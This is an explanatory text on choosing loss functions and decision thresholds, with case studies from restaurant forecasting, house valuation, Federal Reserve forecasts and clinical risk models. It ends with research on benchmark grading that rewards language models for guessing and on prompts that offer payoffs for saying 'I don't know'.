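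The next step is to combine the losses from individual cases into one number. Summing or averaging them treats every case as equally important, which is reasonable for many small decisions, but a firm that one terrible forecast could bankrupt might care more about the largest loss. Even with an average, the loss function applied to each case determines which cases dominate. Coleman gives an example with six areas of between 100 and 100,000 people. In the first set of estimates, every estimate is wrong by 2%. The second set halves the error in the five larger areas but raises the error in the smallest from 2 people to 10. The total error falls from 3,322 people to 1,670, but the average percentage error rises from 2% to 2.5% because the smallest area has the same weight as the largest. Under squared error divided by the true value (p = 2 and q = −1), the average loss falls from 11.1 to 2.9.

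The last step is to test the formula on the person who will bear the losses. Few people can say whether their loss is quadratic, but most can say whether they would rather have one forecast that is wrong by $20,000 or two that are each wrong by $10,000. Someone who prefers the two smaller errors has a loss that grows faster than the error, as squared error does. Someone who is indifferent has something like absolute error, and someone who prefers the single large error has a loss that flattens out as errors grow. It also helps to ask how large an overestimate would be as bad as a $10,000 underestimate.

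Coleman turns such questions into a survey. The decision-maker sees a range of errors paired with true values and rates how acceptable each pair is, from 0% to 100%. Subtracting the rating from 100 gives the loss. Taking logarithms makes the formula linear, so ordinary regression can estimate p and q from the answers. The method assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad and that a bigger error is always worse. It discards any pair rated 0%, because a larger error would have to get the same score. This makes it a poor fit for someone whose losses stop growing once errors are large enough.

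### The restaurant chain

Hennig and Kutlukaya describe a company that had to work through most of these steps. The study was confidential, so they present the company as an invented restaurant chain, but the rankings are real. The chain wanted to predict the turnover of new branches from six facts about each location, such as the number of people living nearby and the number of competitors. It would use the predictions to decide where to open and how much rent to accept.

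They had data on 154 existing branches and compared five ways of fitting a linear formula: least squares and four methods that limit the influence of unusual branches. Huber's method penalizes large errors in proportion to their size instead of squaring them. The bisquare method ignores very distant points, the MM method starts from a fit that resists outliers and then refines it, and least median of squares ignores almost half the data. They tested each method by leaving out one branch at a time, fitting the formula to the other 153 and predicting the missing one. They then had to decide how to score the 154 errors.

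They first considered whether to penalize overestimates more than underestimates. If the company overestimates a branch's turnover, it may lose the money it spends there, while an underestimate may lead it to turn down a good site or equip it too sparingly. They decided to treat money lost and money not earned as equally bad. This is probably their most debatable choice, and they accept that a more cautious company would have needed an asymmetric loss.

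They rejected squared error because of how it weighs large errors against small ones. Suppose one formula is wrong by 10,000 on one branch and 10 on another, and a second formula is wrong by 9,990 and 20. The second has the lower squared error, because cutting 10 from the large error lowers the total more than adding 10 to the small one raises it. If the errors are amounts of money, both formulas lose 10,010, and absolute error scores them as equal.

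But a given difference in turnover usually changes profit less at a large branch than at a small one, so the company could tolerate bigger errors at large branches. This suggested using relative error. The managers could also respond if a branch did far worse than expected, by cutting staff, running a campaign or closing it within months. Once an error was large, a further increase hardly mattered, so the loss should level off. This ruled out absolute error, which keeps growing as predictions get worse.

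Hennig and Kutlukaya therefore capped the loss. They chose a cap partly because they could explain it to the company: beyond a certain relative error, a prediction is "essentially useless". The company set this limit at 10% of the true turnover. With r as the relative error and c as the limit, the loss was

r² if r is at most c, and c² if r is larger.

The company wanted useful predictions for as many branches as possible, so below the cap they used the square of the error, which penalises small errors only lightly. A square-root curve would have favoured methods that predict a few branches almost perfectly.

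The predictions were much worse than the company had hoped. Each method came within 10% for at most 49 of the 154 branches, less than a third. After the company raised the limit to 20%, four of the five methods gave useful predictions for more than half the branches. The table gives each method's average loss as a percentage above the lowest in its column, calculated from the published values.

| Method | Squared error | Absolute error | Capped at 10% | Capped at 20% | Branches within 10% | Branches within 20% |
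|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 38 | 81 |
| Huber | **lowest** | 0.6% | **lowest** | 0.8% | 42 | 83 |
| Bisquare | 14.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 49 | 86 |
| MM | 10.0% | **lowest** | 1.0% | **lowest** | 49 | 85 |
| Least median of squares | 15.3% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 39 | 75 |

Least squares comes second under squared error and last under the loss the company finally accepted, while the MM method moves from third to first. Many of the other gaps are tiny, and with only 154 branches a difference of less than 1% could easily be luck. The larger gaps are more convincing. Squared error makes the MM and bisquare methods look at least 10% worse than Huber's, mainly because of a few unusual branches whose errors the capped loss would count only up to a limit.

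### Changing the loss after seeing the results

When the company raised its limit, the best-performing method changed from Huber's to the MM method. Choosing a model in response to the data can make results look more certain than they are, and Hennig and Kutlukaya expect that changing a loss function this way is at least as dangerous. It is also harder to analyse, because statisticians study model choice by assuming that one model is true and calculating how often a procedure fails to choose it, and there is no true loss function to assume.

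They defend the change in this case because the company may have had the looser limit in mind all along and failed to communicate it, and because people revise their judgments when they learn something. They advise changing the loss only when the results under the original one are clearly unsatisfactory.

That advice is a bit too permissive. A 15% error does the same harm however poor the predictions are. If the company chose 10% because a larger error would lead it to sign a bad lease, raising the limit only relabelled bad predictions as useful. If 10% was only a hope for accuracy, it didn't measure cost, and the company was right to replace it. Before changing a loss, it helps to ask what the new version implies about the consequences of an error, and whether anyone would have accepted that before seeing the results.

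The risk is greater when the person choosing the loss has a stake in the outcome. Coleman warns that forecasters can easily pick values of p and q that make their own forecasts look better than their competitors', and wants only disinterested people to use his method. A simple safeguard is to write down the loss before the comparison and, if it changes later, to report the results under both versions.

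### The LINEX loss

A capped loss suits harm that levels off. For harm that grows steeply in one direction only, economists often use the LINEX loss, which Hal Varian introduced in 1975 in a study of property-tax assessment. The name is short for "linear-exponential". For an estimate x and an outcome y, the loss is

L(x, y) = b × [exp(a(x − y)) − a(x − y) − 1].

The constant b only sets the scale. If a is positive, the loss grows exponentially when the estimate is too high and roughly in proportion to the error when it is far too low. If a is negative, the two sides swap. A positive a suits tax assessment, because valuing a house too low loses tax roughly in proportion to the error, while valuing it far too high may lead to an appeal and legal costs. The table shows the loss with a and b both set to 1.

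| Size of error | Loss if too high | Loss if too low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0052 | 0.0048 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 16.1 | 2.05 | 7.8 |

For small errors, the loss is nearly quadratic and almost the same in either direction. The asymmetry only appears when a times the error is around 1 or more. The right value of a therefore depends on the units, and a value calibrated for prices in dollars would be badly wrong for prices in thousands of dollars.

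To find the best estimate, take the expected loss and set its slope with respect to x to zero. This gives exp(ax) × E[exp(−aY)] = 1, or

x = −(1/a) × log E[exp(−aY)].

If Y is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(−aY)] = exp(−aμ + a²σ²/2), and the best estimate simplifies to

x = μ − aσ²/2.

The best estimate shifts from the mean, away from the more costly error, by half the asymmetry parameter times the variance. In the newsvendor example, demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If a shortage is the worse mistake, with a = −0.05, the best estimate is 100 + 0.05 × 400 / 2 = 110. If better forecasting halves the standard deviation to 10, the best estimate falls to 102.5, so the safety margin shrinks to a quarter. Under unequal costs per unit, it would shrink only to half. The choice between these losses affects how much a firm should cut its safety margin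 as its forecasts improve.

The LINEX parameter a is harder to choose than to use. Cressie suggests what he calls a back-of-the-envelope method for flood forecasts. In 2022, the head of Australia's insurance industry body said that 3% of the money spent on such disasters goes to prevention and 97% to cleaning up. Cressie takes this as a reason to forecast the 97% quantile of a river's peak height, which for a normal distribution is 1.88 standard deviations (σ) above the mean. He then sets a to −3.76/σ, which moves the LINEX estimate above the mean by the same amount.

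This approach has two problems. How a country divides its spending between prevention and cleanup doesn't measure the cost of forecasting a river too high or too low. The formula also makes the loss depend on σ, the uncertainty of the forecast, although a flooded house costs the same however confident the forecaster was. If σ is half a metre, a forecast one metre too low counts as about 280 times as bad as one a metre too high. If σ is a quarter of a metre, the ratio is about 240,000. It would be better to ask what an unnecessary evacuation and an unexpected flood would each cost at a few different heights, and fit the parameter *a* to the answers.

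### An estate agent's losses

Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, fitted a loss this way. They interviewed an estate agent who values houses for people about to sell. If the valuation is too low, the owner may sell too cheaply. If it is too high, the house may sit on the market for months or not sell at all. In either case the owner might seek compensation, so an error could cost the agent more than the amount of the error.

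After long discussions, the agent suggested typical losses for a series of assumed errors. Cain and Janssen fitted three curves to those points. When the loss was proportional to the error, each dollar too low cost about $0.99 and each dollar too high about $1.47, a ratio of 1.48. When the loss was proportional to the squared error instead, the ratio was 1.44. The third curve, LINEX, had a parameter a of 0.0000212 per dollar.

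They predicted prices by combining a regression on 133 houses, which had sold for about $110,000 on average, with the agent's beliefs about what each feature of a house was worth. For a fairly typical house, the mean prediction was $111,195 with a standard deviation of about $8,350. For a less typical one, it was $86,876 with a standard deviation of about $8,730. The table shows how much each loss function lowered the estimate.

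| Loss | Typical house | Less typical house |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the error | −$2,030 | −$2,122 |
| Squared on each side | −$1,211 | −$1,266 |
| LINEX | −$740 | −$808 |

All three curves describe the same agent, but the largest adjustment is almost three times the smallest. The LINEX adjustment is small because, with the agent's value of a, overvaluing a house by $10,000 costs only 15% more than undervaluing it by $10,000. At $50,000, overvaluing costs twice as much as undervaluing, but errors of that size almost never happen when the standard deviation is about $8,000. The agent found the adjustments plausible, except that those from the squared and LINEX losses seemed a little small.

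The differences between these estimates have little effect on expected loss. Cain and Janssen calculate that using the unadjusted mean raises the expected loss by only about 3%, 2% and 1% under the three losses. If the proportional loss is the right one and the agent uses the LINEX estimate instead, the expected loss is about 1% above its minimum. With costs this close to equal, the agent would gain more from a better price model than from more questions about losses.

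Cain and Janssen's interviews were also limited because they captured only one agent's estimates of, among other things, how likely an unhappy client would be to sue and how a court would rule. Nobody compared those estimates with actual claims.

### Reading a loss off past forecasts

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, ask whether one can infer a forecaster's loss from a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which is useful when nobody can interview the forecaster. They assume that the forecasts were the best available under some loss from a known family, and look for the member that fits the record.

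In the version they applied to economic forecasts, the loss is the squared error, weighted by α if the forecast was too low and by 1 − α if it was too high. A forecaster who minimises this loss balances the weighted errors on the two sides. In the simplest case, α is therefore the share of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high. If a forecaster's underestimates add up to 6 percentage points and the overestimates to 4, α is 0.4, and overestimates must have counted 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as much as underestimates.

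Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied this method to 108 participants in a long-running American survey of professional forecasters. Ninety had, on average, predicted too little growth in national output, which would be a mistake if they wanted to minimise squared error. A standard test rejected the hypothesis of unbiased forecasts for 29 of the forecasters. But most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5, so weighting overestimates up to 2.3 times as heavily as underestimates would be enough to explain the pattern.

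Guler, Ng and Xiao, in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*, studied the Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth from 1969 to 2000. If unequal costs per unit of error lead a forecaster to report the 40% quantile, for example, outcomes should fall below the forecasts 40% of the time. They tested a range of quantiles and found that the forecasts were consistent with levels from 30% to 45%. That would make overpredicting growth roughly 1.5 times as costly as underpredicting it, within a range of 1.2 to 2.3. They suggest that the Fed may have been more averse to overprediction because forecasting a recovery that never comes could lead it to raise interest rates while the economy is still weak.

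They also examined an electronics manufacturer's shipment forecasts for 90 combinations of product and location. The estimates clustered around the 80% quantile, so forecasting too little seemed to be about four times as costly as forecasting too much. The analysis left out months with no shipments, even if the firm had forecast some. If those months were genuine zeros, any shipments forecast for them were too many, and the true ratio would be above four.

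However, the forecasters may have been wrong. An optimistic sales department would produce the same high forecasts as a careful one that fears running out of stock. If we know only the average error, we can explain almost any bias by choosing a suitable value of α.

Elliott and colleagues have a partial answer. A forecaster with asymmetric costs should still use all available information, so past errors and past growth should not help predict the weighted errors. Each of these variables gives another estimate of α, and if no single α fits them all, asymmetric costs can't be the whole explanation. When Elliott and colleagues required equal costs, this kind of test rejected 19 to 56 of the 108 forecasters at the 5% level, depending on the variables used. When they allowed unequal costs, rejections in most versions fell to about the number expected by chance.

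This support is weaker than it may seem, because many of the participants had made only a few dozen forecasts, and Elliott and colleagues concede that their test would often miss a real misuse of information in samples that small. A steady bias is even harder to detect, since a forecaster who always lowers their growth forecasts by half a point for no reason looks just like one who prefers to err on the low side.

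The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts illustrate the difficulty. Guler and colleagues cite research by Capistrán, which found that the forecasts were systematically too low before Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and too high from then until 1998. The relative costs of forecasting too high and too low may have reversed when the chairman changed. Forecasters who were slow to recognise trends would also have left this record, because inflation rose for much of the earlier period and fell for much of the later one.

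To tell error from preference, a researcher needs evidence about costs that doesn't come from the forecasts. Elliott and colleagues looked for some in another survey that lists each participant's employer. They expected academics to have less reason to shade their forecasts than economists in banks and industry. The estimates for academics were closer to equal costs, but the sample included only six academics. The best evidence would be a statement of costs made before the forecasts. Guler and colleagues mention a research institute at the University of Iowa that openly considered treating shortfalls in forecast tax revenue as up to ten times as costly as surpluses. Anyone could compare its later forecasts with that range. Without such a statement, it is better to ask the forecaster about an estimated cost ratio than to adopt it as the loss.

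### Can anyone justify the choice?

Although the restaurant company's data were in money, a seemingly objective measure, Hennig and Kutlukaya still had to decide whether a lost investment was as bad as a missed opportunity and at what point a prediction became useless. They argue that no calculation could have made these decisions for them, because it would have needed another loss function to define "best".

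They call such choices subjective, using the word broadly for any decision for which no formal rule is uniquely justified. Such a decision need not be arbitrary. Experts can discuss it, give reasons and often agree, although two groups may reasonably choose different losses.

The argument is sound, but it applies to only part of a loss function, because much of the function consists of factual claims. The estate agent's loss depends on how often clients sue, and the restaurant chain's cap depends on how quickly managers can rescue a failing branch. Records could show that the assumed figure for either is wrong. Judgment is needed only for what the facts can't settle, such as how much an owner's money should count compared with the agent's.

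Where choosing a loss requires judgment, Hennig and Kutlukaya recommend arguing for each of its properties separately. If there are good reasons for the loss to grow faster than the error, but none for a specific rate, they would use squared error and admit that they chose the exact rate by convention. They also suggest listing the properties a loss must have and checking how much the results vary across all losses with those properties, though they concede that this is often impractical.

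Coleman describes a version that takes less work, which is to write down a few reasonable losses and check whether they rank the candidates in the same way. In the restaurant case the rankings differ, but least median of squares never does better than fourth. Huber's method is within 1% of the best under all four losses, so the company could have used it without settling the argument about the cap.

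## Yes-or-no decisions: from the cost of each error to a threshold

Many decisions are a choice between two actions rather than an estimate of a quantity. A doctor operates or doesn't, and a bank approves a payment or refuses it. The loss function is then a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and outcome. The shop deciding whether to stock a seventh ornament faced this kind of choice, and it compared the chance of a sale with a threshold of 37.5%.

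### From four costs to one threshold

| | The event happens | It doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Hit: cost H | False alarm: cost F |
| Don't act | Miss: cost M | Correct rejection: cost R |

If the event has probability p, acting has an expected loss of pH + (1 − p)F and not acting has an expected loss of pM + (1 − p)R. Acting is better when p(M − H) is larger than (1 − p)(F − R), so the threshold is

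(F − R) / [(F − R) + (M − H)].

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and adds two conditions: a false alarm must cost more than a correct rejection, and a miss must cost more than a hit. If only the first condition fails, acting is the best choice at any probability, so the decision doesn't require a prediction.

When correct decisions have no cost, the threshold simplifies to F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. At that probability, acting and not acting have the same expected cost, since 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. At 10%, the expected cost is 0.9 for acting and 1.9 for not acting, so it is right to act even though the event probably won't happen.

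Doctors often find it easier to name a threshold than to say how much worse one error is than the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) interprets a 5% threshold as accepting up to 19 false positives for each true positive. Its main example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds between 5% and 40%. A 5% threshold implies that failing to give advanced surgery to a woman with cancer is 19 times as bad as giving it to a woman without cancer, while a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times as bad.

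Correct decisions usually have costs too. Suppose an untreated illness costs 10, and a treatment costs 5 and always works. Treating a sick patient saves 5, and treating a healthy one loses 5, so the right threshold is 5 / (5 + 5) = 50%. Entering 10 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 0 for the correct decisions gives 5/15, or 33%, because it leaves out the cost of treating sick patients.

Elkan found another problem in the cost table that came with a dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Elkan argues that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost.

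To show the effect, he compares two groups of four customers. In the first, which has one customer of each of the four kinds, the bank earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. In the second, all four customers borrow and repay, so the bank gains 4. The two results differ by 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

The table is still useful because its entries are regrets and, as with the umbrella, minimising expected regret leads to the same choice as minimising expected loss. With either table, the bank should refuse a loan when the probability of default is above 1/6. The totals are misleading only when someone compares different groups of customers, as Elkan did. To avoid the problem, he advises recording benefits instead of costs, all measured from the bank's position before the decision.

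Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. If it approves a payment, it loses the whole amount when the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% when it is legitimate. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

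### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A 5% threshold works only if the predictions are calibrated, meaning that the event happens to about 5% of the people with a predicted risk of 5%, about 20% of those with a predicted risk of 20%, and so on. Suppose a model's predictions are half of everyone's true risk. A patient with a true risk of 8% then has a predicted risk of 4% and goes untreated, for an expected loss of 0.08 × 19 = 1.52, compared with 0.92 if treated.

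A model can rank patients correctly and still lead to bad decisions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change how it ranks the women. But no prediction could then exceed 1%, so no woman would get advanced surgery, however likely she was to have cancer.

A calibrated model can also be useless. If 10% of a clinic's patients are ill, a model that predicts 10% for everyone is perfectly calibrated. With a 5% threshold, the clinic would treat every patient, a decision it could have made from the 10% rate alone. Calibration also concerns only the recorded outcome, which may be a poor proxy for the illness itself.

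Models often lose their calibration when they move to a place where the event is more or less common. Elkan shows how to correct for this if the cases in the new place resemble the cases in the old one, and likewise for the non-cases. His result is simplest in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the event in the new population / odds of the event in the old population).

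In the data that Van Calster and colleagues use to test ADNEX, 49% of 894 women had a malignant tumour. Suppose a model calibrated for these women gives a 30% risk to a patient at a clinic where only 10% of tumours are malignant. The odds of malignancy are 0.111 at the clinic and 0.961 in the data, so adjusting for the difference lowers her odds from 0.43 to 0.43 × 0.111 / 0.961, or about 0.05. That is a probability of 4.7%, just below the 5% threshold.

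This correction isn't enough if cases at the new clinic look different, for example because doctors find tumours earlier. The clinic then has to compare predictions with outcomes among its own patients. Elkan recommends something similar for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that usually rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The user can find the score in the data at which the event happens 5% of the time and use that score as the cut-off.

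### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a clinic has a threshold, it can compare screening rules by the total cost of their errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the clinic must choose whom to send for a scan. A broad rule finds 90 of the cases but also sends 400 healthy people. A narrow rule finds 60 cases and sends 50 healthy people. The table uses a cost of 19 for each missed case and 1 for each false alarm.

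| | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rule | 90 | 400 | 59% | **590** | **0.069** |
| Narrow rule | 60 | 50 | **91%** | 810 | 0.057 |
| Scan everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 900 | 0.053 |
| Scan nobody | 0 | 0 | 90% | 1,900 | 0 |

The narrow rule has much higher accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, but the broad rule costs 220 less. Accuracy gives a missed case and a needless scan equal weight. By that measure, scanning nobody is only one percentage point worse than the narrow rule.

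The last column shows net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a formula that is equivalent to

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of people and t is the threshold. At 5%, the last factor is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one case found. The broad rule's net benefit is 0.09 − 0.4/19 = 0.069, so it is as good as a rule that finds 69 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. Multiplying this by 1,000 people and 19 per case gives 1,310, which is what the broad rule saves compared with scanning nobody.

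The average risk of 10% is above the 5% threshold, so the natural comparison is with scanning everyone. The narrow rule adds very little to that, with a net benefit of 0.057 compared with 0.053.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people with different error costs can each find the net benefit at their own threshold. The table gives the net benefit of the two rules at a few thresholds.

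| Threshold | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Scan everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.086 | 0.059 | **0.091** |
| 5% | **0.069** | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.046 | **0.054** | 0.000 |
| 20% | −0.010 | **0.048** | −0.125 |

Below a threshold of 2%, the clinic should scan everyone. The broad rule is best from 2% to about 8%, and the narrow rule from there to 55%. Above 55%, the clinic shouldn't scan anyone. If a model gives each person a probability, the people it flags also change with the threshold, so one has to recount its hits and false alarms at each point of the curve.

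Net benefit leaves out the cost of applying the rule. The broad rule's advantage equals the cost of 220 false alarms per 1,000 people, or 0.22 of a false alarm per person. If the broad rule needed an extra blood test that cost each person more than that, the narrow rule would be better.

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for medical models. One of their two criteria was whether a measure is proper, meaning that no set of wrong probabilities can be expected to score better than the correct ones. Accuracy isn't proper when the threshold for a scan is 5%. At that threshold, people with a true risk of 10% should all get a scan, and 90% of those scans will be false alarms. If a faulty model puts their risk at 4%, none of them get a scan. This error raises accuracy for the group from 10% to 90%, but it doesn't raise net benefit.

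The other criterion was that a measure should either describe purely statistical performance or account properly for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. Only F1, a popular score that combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, met neither.

They also warn against choosing the threshold with a statistical formula. A common one maximises the Youden index, which is the share of cases the rule catches plus the share of non-cases it clears, minus 1. With 100 cases and 900 non-cases, missing one case lowers the index by 1/100, and one false alarm lowers it by 1/900. A miss therefore counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, whatever the disease, and the implied threshold is 10%, the same as the prevalence. The index is 0.46 for the broad rule and 0.54 for the narrow one, so it favours the narrow rule, although the broad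 rule is better for a clinic whose threshold is 5%.

### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

Researchers who don't want to commit to a threshold usually report the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of cases that a model catches against the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a model whose scores don't distinguish the two groups and 1 for a perfect model. For ADNEX it was 0.91.

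In 2009, the statistician David Hand argued that the area implies different costs for each classifier. His argument rewrites the area as an average loss. Suppose a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, so that the best threshold is t, and the user of a calibrated model always applies that threshold. Now let t vary, with each value occurring as often as the model itself predicts that probability. The average loss is then

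2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − area),

where π is the prevalence. A larger area therefore means a lower average loss, but each model has its own average, because each makes different predictions.

The two screening rules show the effect. Of the people the broad rule flags, 18% are cases, compared with 2% of those it doesn't flag. For the narrow rule, the figures are 55% and 4.5%. If each person's prediction is the share of cases in their group, the broad rule has an area of 0.73 and the narrow rule 0.77. The broad rule's area gives roughly equal weight to thresholds of 2% and 18%. The narrow rule's area gives 89% of the weight to a threshold of 4.5% and the rest to 55%. But a clinic's error costs don't depend on which rule it is considering. At this clinic's 5% threshold, the broad rule costs less despite its smaller area.

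Hand proposed a replacement, the H measure, which averages over the same distribution of costs for every classifier, although someone still has to choose that distribution.

In a 2011 reply, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri traced the inconsistency to Hand's assumption that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. If users instead flag an arbitrary share of people without considering costs, the area under the ROC curve measures average loss in the same way for every classifier. This makes the measure consistent, but it assumes that users ignore costs they should consider when making the decision.

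Van Calster and colleagues give a simpler defence: the area under the ROC curve measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases and was never meant to reflect costs. They see no grounds for calling it misleading, even when cases are rare. They are more critical of a common substitute, the area under the precision-recall curve, because it ignores healthy people the model correctly clears and changes with the prevalence. Their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), recommends reporting the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predictions for people with and without the event.

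They also say that no value of the area is high enough to show that a model is useful. *Decision curve analysis* compares two models that predict the result of a prostate biopsy. One had a larger area (0.67 compared with 0.61), but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from these facts alone which model would lead to better decisions.

Hand's objection therefore matters most to people who choose a model only by the area under its ROC curve, which Van Calster and colleagues don't recommend either. The area is a reasonable summary of how well a model ranks cases, but a clinic that can name even a rough range of thresholds should choose by net benefit over that range.

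### The option to decline

A doctor who is unsure can also refer the patient to a specialist. Suppose a referral has a loss of 0.5 and the specialist is always right. With the error costs from before, not treating has an expected loss of 19p and treating has an expected loss of 1 − p. Referral has the lowest expected loss when both are above 0.5, which happens when p is between 2.6% and 50%, so there are now two thresholds instead of one. A referral with a loss above 0.95 would never be worthwhile, because the better of treating and not treating has an expected loss of at most 0.95, which it reaches at the 5% threshold.

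Language models have a similar option, which is to reply "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading these models gives them no reason to use it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Because a wrong answer is penalized no more than declining, the threshold for answering is zero, and the best strategy is to guess whenever there is any chance of being right.

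Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and their best guesses on the other 40 are right a quarter of the time. If one responds "I don't know" to those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60, while the second scores 70 and makes 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, but they suspect that "I don't know" would score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

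The grading argument is about why false statements persist. Kalai and colleagues say these statements originate in an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays after this stage. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but developers who want high benchmark scores have a reason not to.

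Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. An answer then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 50% the penalty is 1, and for t = 90% it is 9. For t = 75%, the September 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds. With that penalty, a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though the instructions told it to be 75% sure. With the correct penalty of 3, the guessing model in the example above would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, and the other would still score 60.

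Some exams have penalized wrong answers for years, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same, because a separate test of hallucination would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing. They also want each benchmark to state its target, so that one model can be the best at every target. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model does better when it is high, and a model that guesses more does better when it is low.

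They concede that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They would accept arbitrary or even random targets. Testing a model with these could show whether it adjusts its behaviour to the stakes, but not which stakes it should assume when none are stated.

### Tests of stated payoffs

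*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompt alone could get models to choose better which questions to decline. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected score only when the model's confidence was above 70%. It also asked the model to state its confidence and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model declined, Zong and colleagues asked it to guess anyway, to check whether it would have been wrong.

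The I-CALM paper compared its prompt with a plain request for an answer and with an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. It also tried sorting a model's answers by stated confidence and keeping only as many of the top ones as the model had given under the I-CALM prompt.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | answers 97%, 53% wrong | answers 99.9%, 44% wrong | answers 96%, 68% wrong |
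| "I don't know" allowed | answers 29%, 22% wrong | answers 70%, 33% wrong | answers 0.2%, 12% wrong |
| Most confident answers | answers 56%, 32% wrong | answers 71%, 33% wrong | answers 45%, 57% wrong |
| I-CALM | answers 56%, 36% wrong | answers 71%, 32% wrong | answers 45%, 52% wrong |

The I-CALM prompt reduced the share of wrong answers for all three models, and it avoided Llama's near-total refusal to answer. But if a model's confidence matched its accuracy and it answered only when more than 70% confident, at most 30% of its answers would be wrong, and all three models exceeded that rate.

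To measure how well a model chose which questions to decline, Zong and colleagues subtracted the share of right answers it withheld from the share of wrong answers it withheld. They report that I-CALM improved this score by an average of 28.7% over the best method that answered the same number of questions. Most of that average comes from Llama, whose score improved by 78%. Gemini's score improved by 16%, and GPT-5 mini's was 8% worse.

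GPT-5 mini followed the payoffs only loosely when Zong and colleagues changed them. They first raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Its share of wrong answers went from 41.8% to 42.5%. They then restored the original penalty and offered 40 points for declining. A right answer still earned only 1 point, so the model should have stopped answering altogether. It became more cautious, and its share of wrong answers fell to 28.5%, but it still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right.

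Announcing a reward for declining therefore has some effect, but the model doesn't seem to calculate expected scores. Zong and colleagues note that earlier work also found that models didn't respond to large changes in the penalty.

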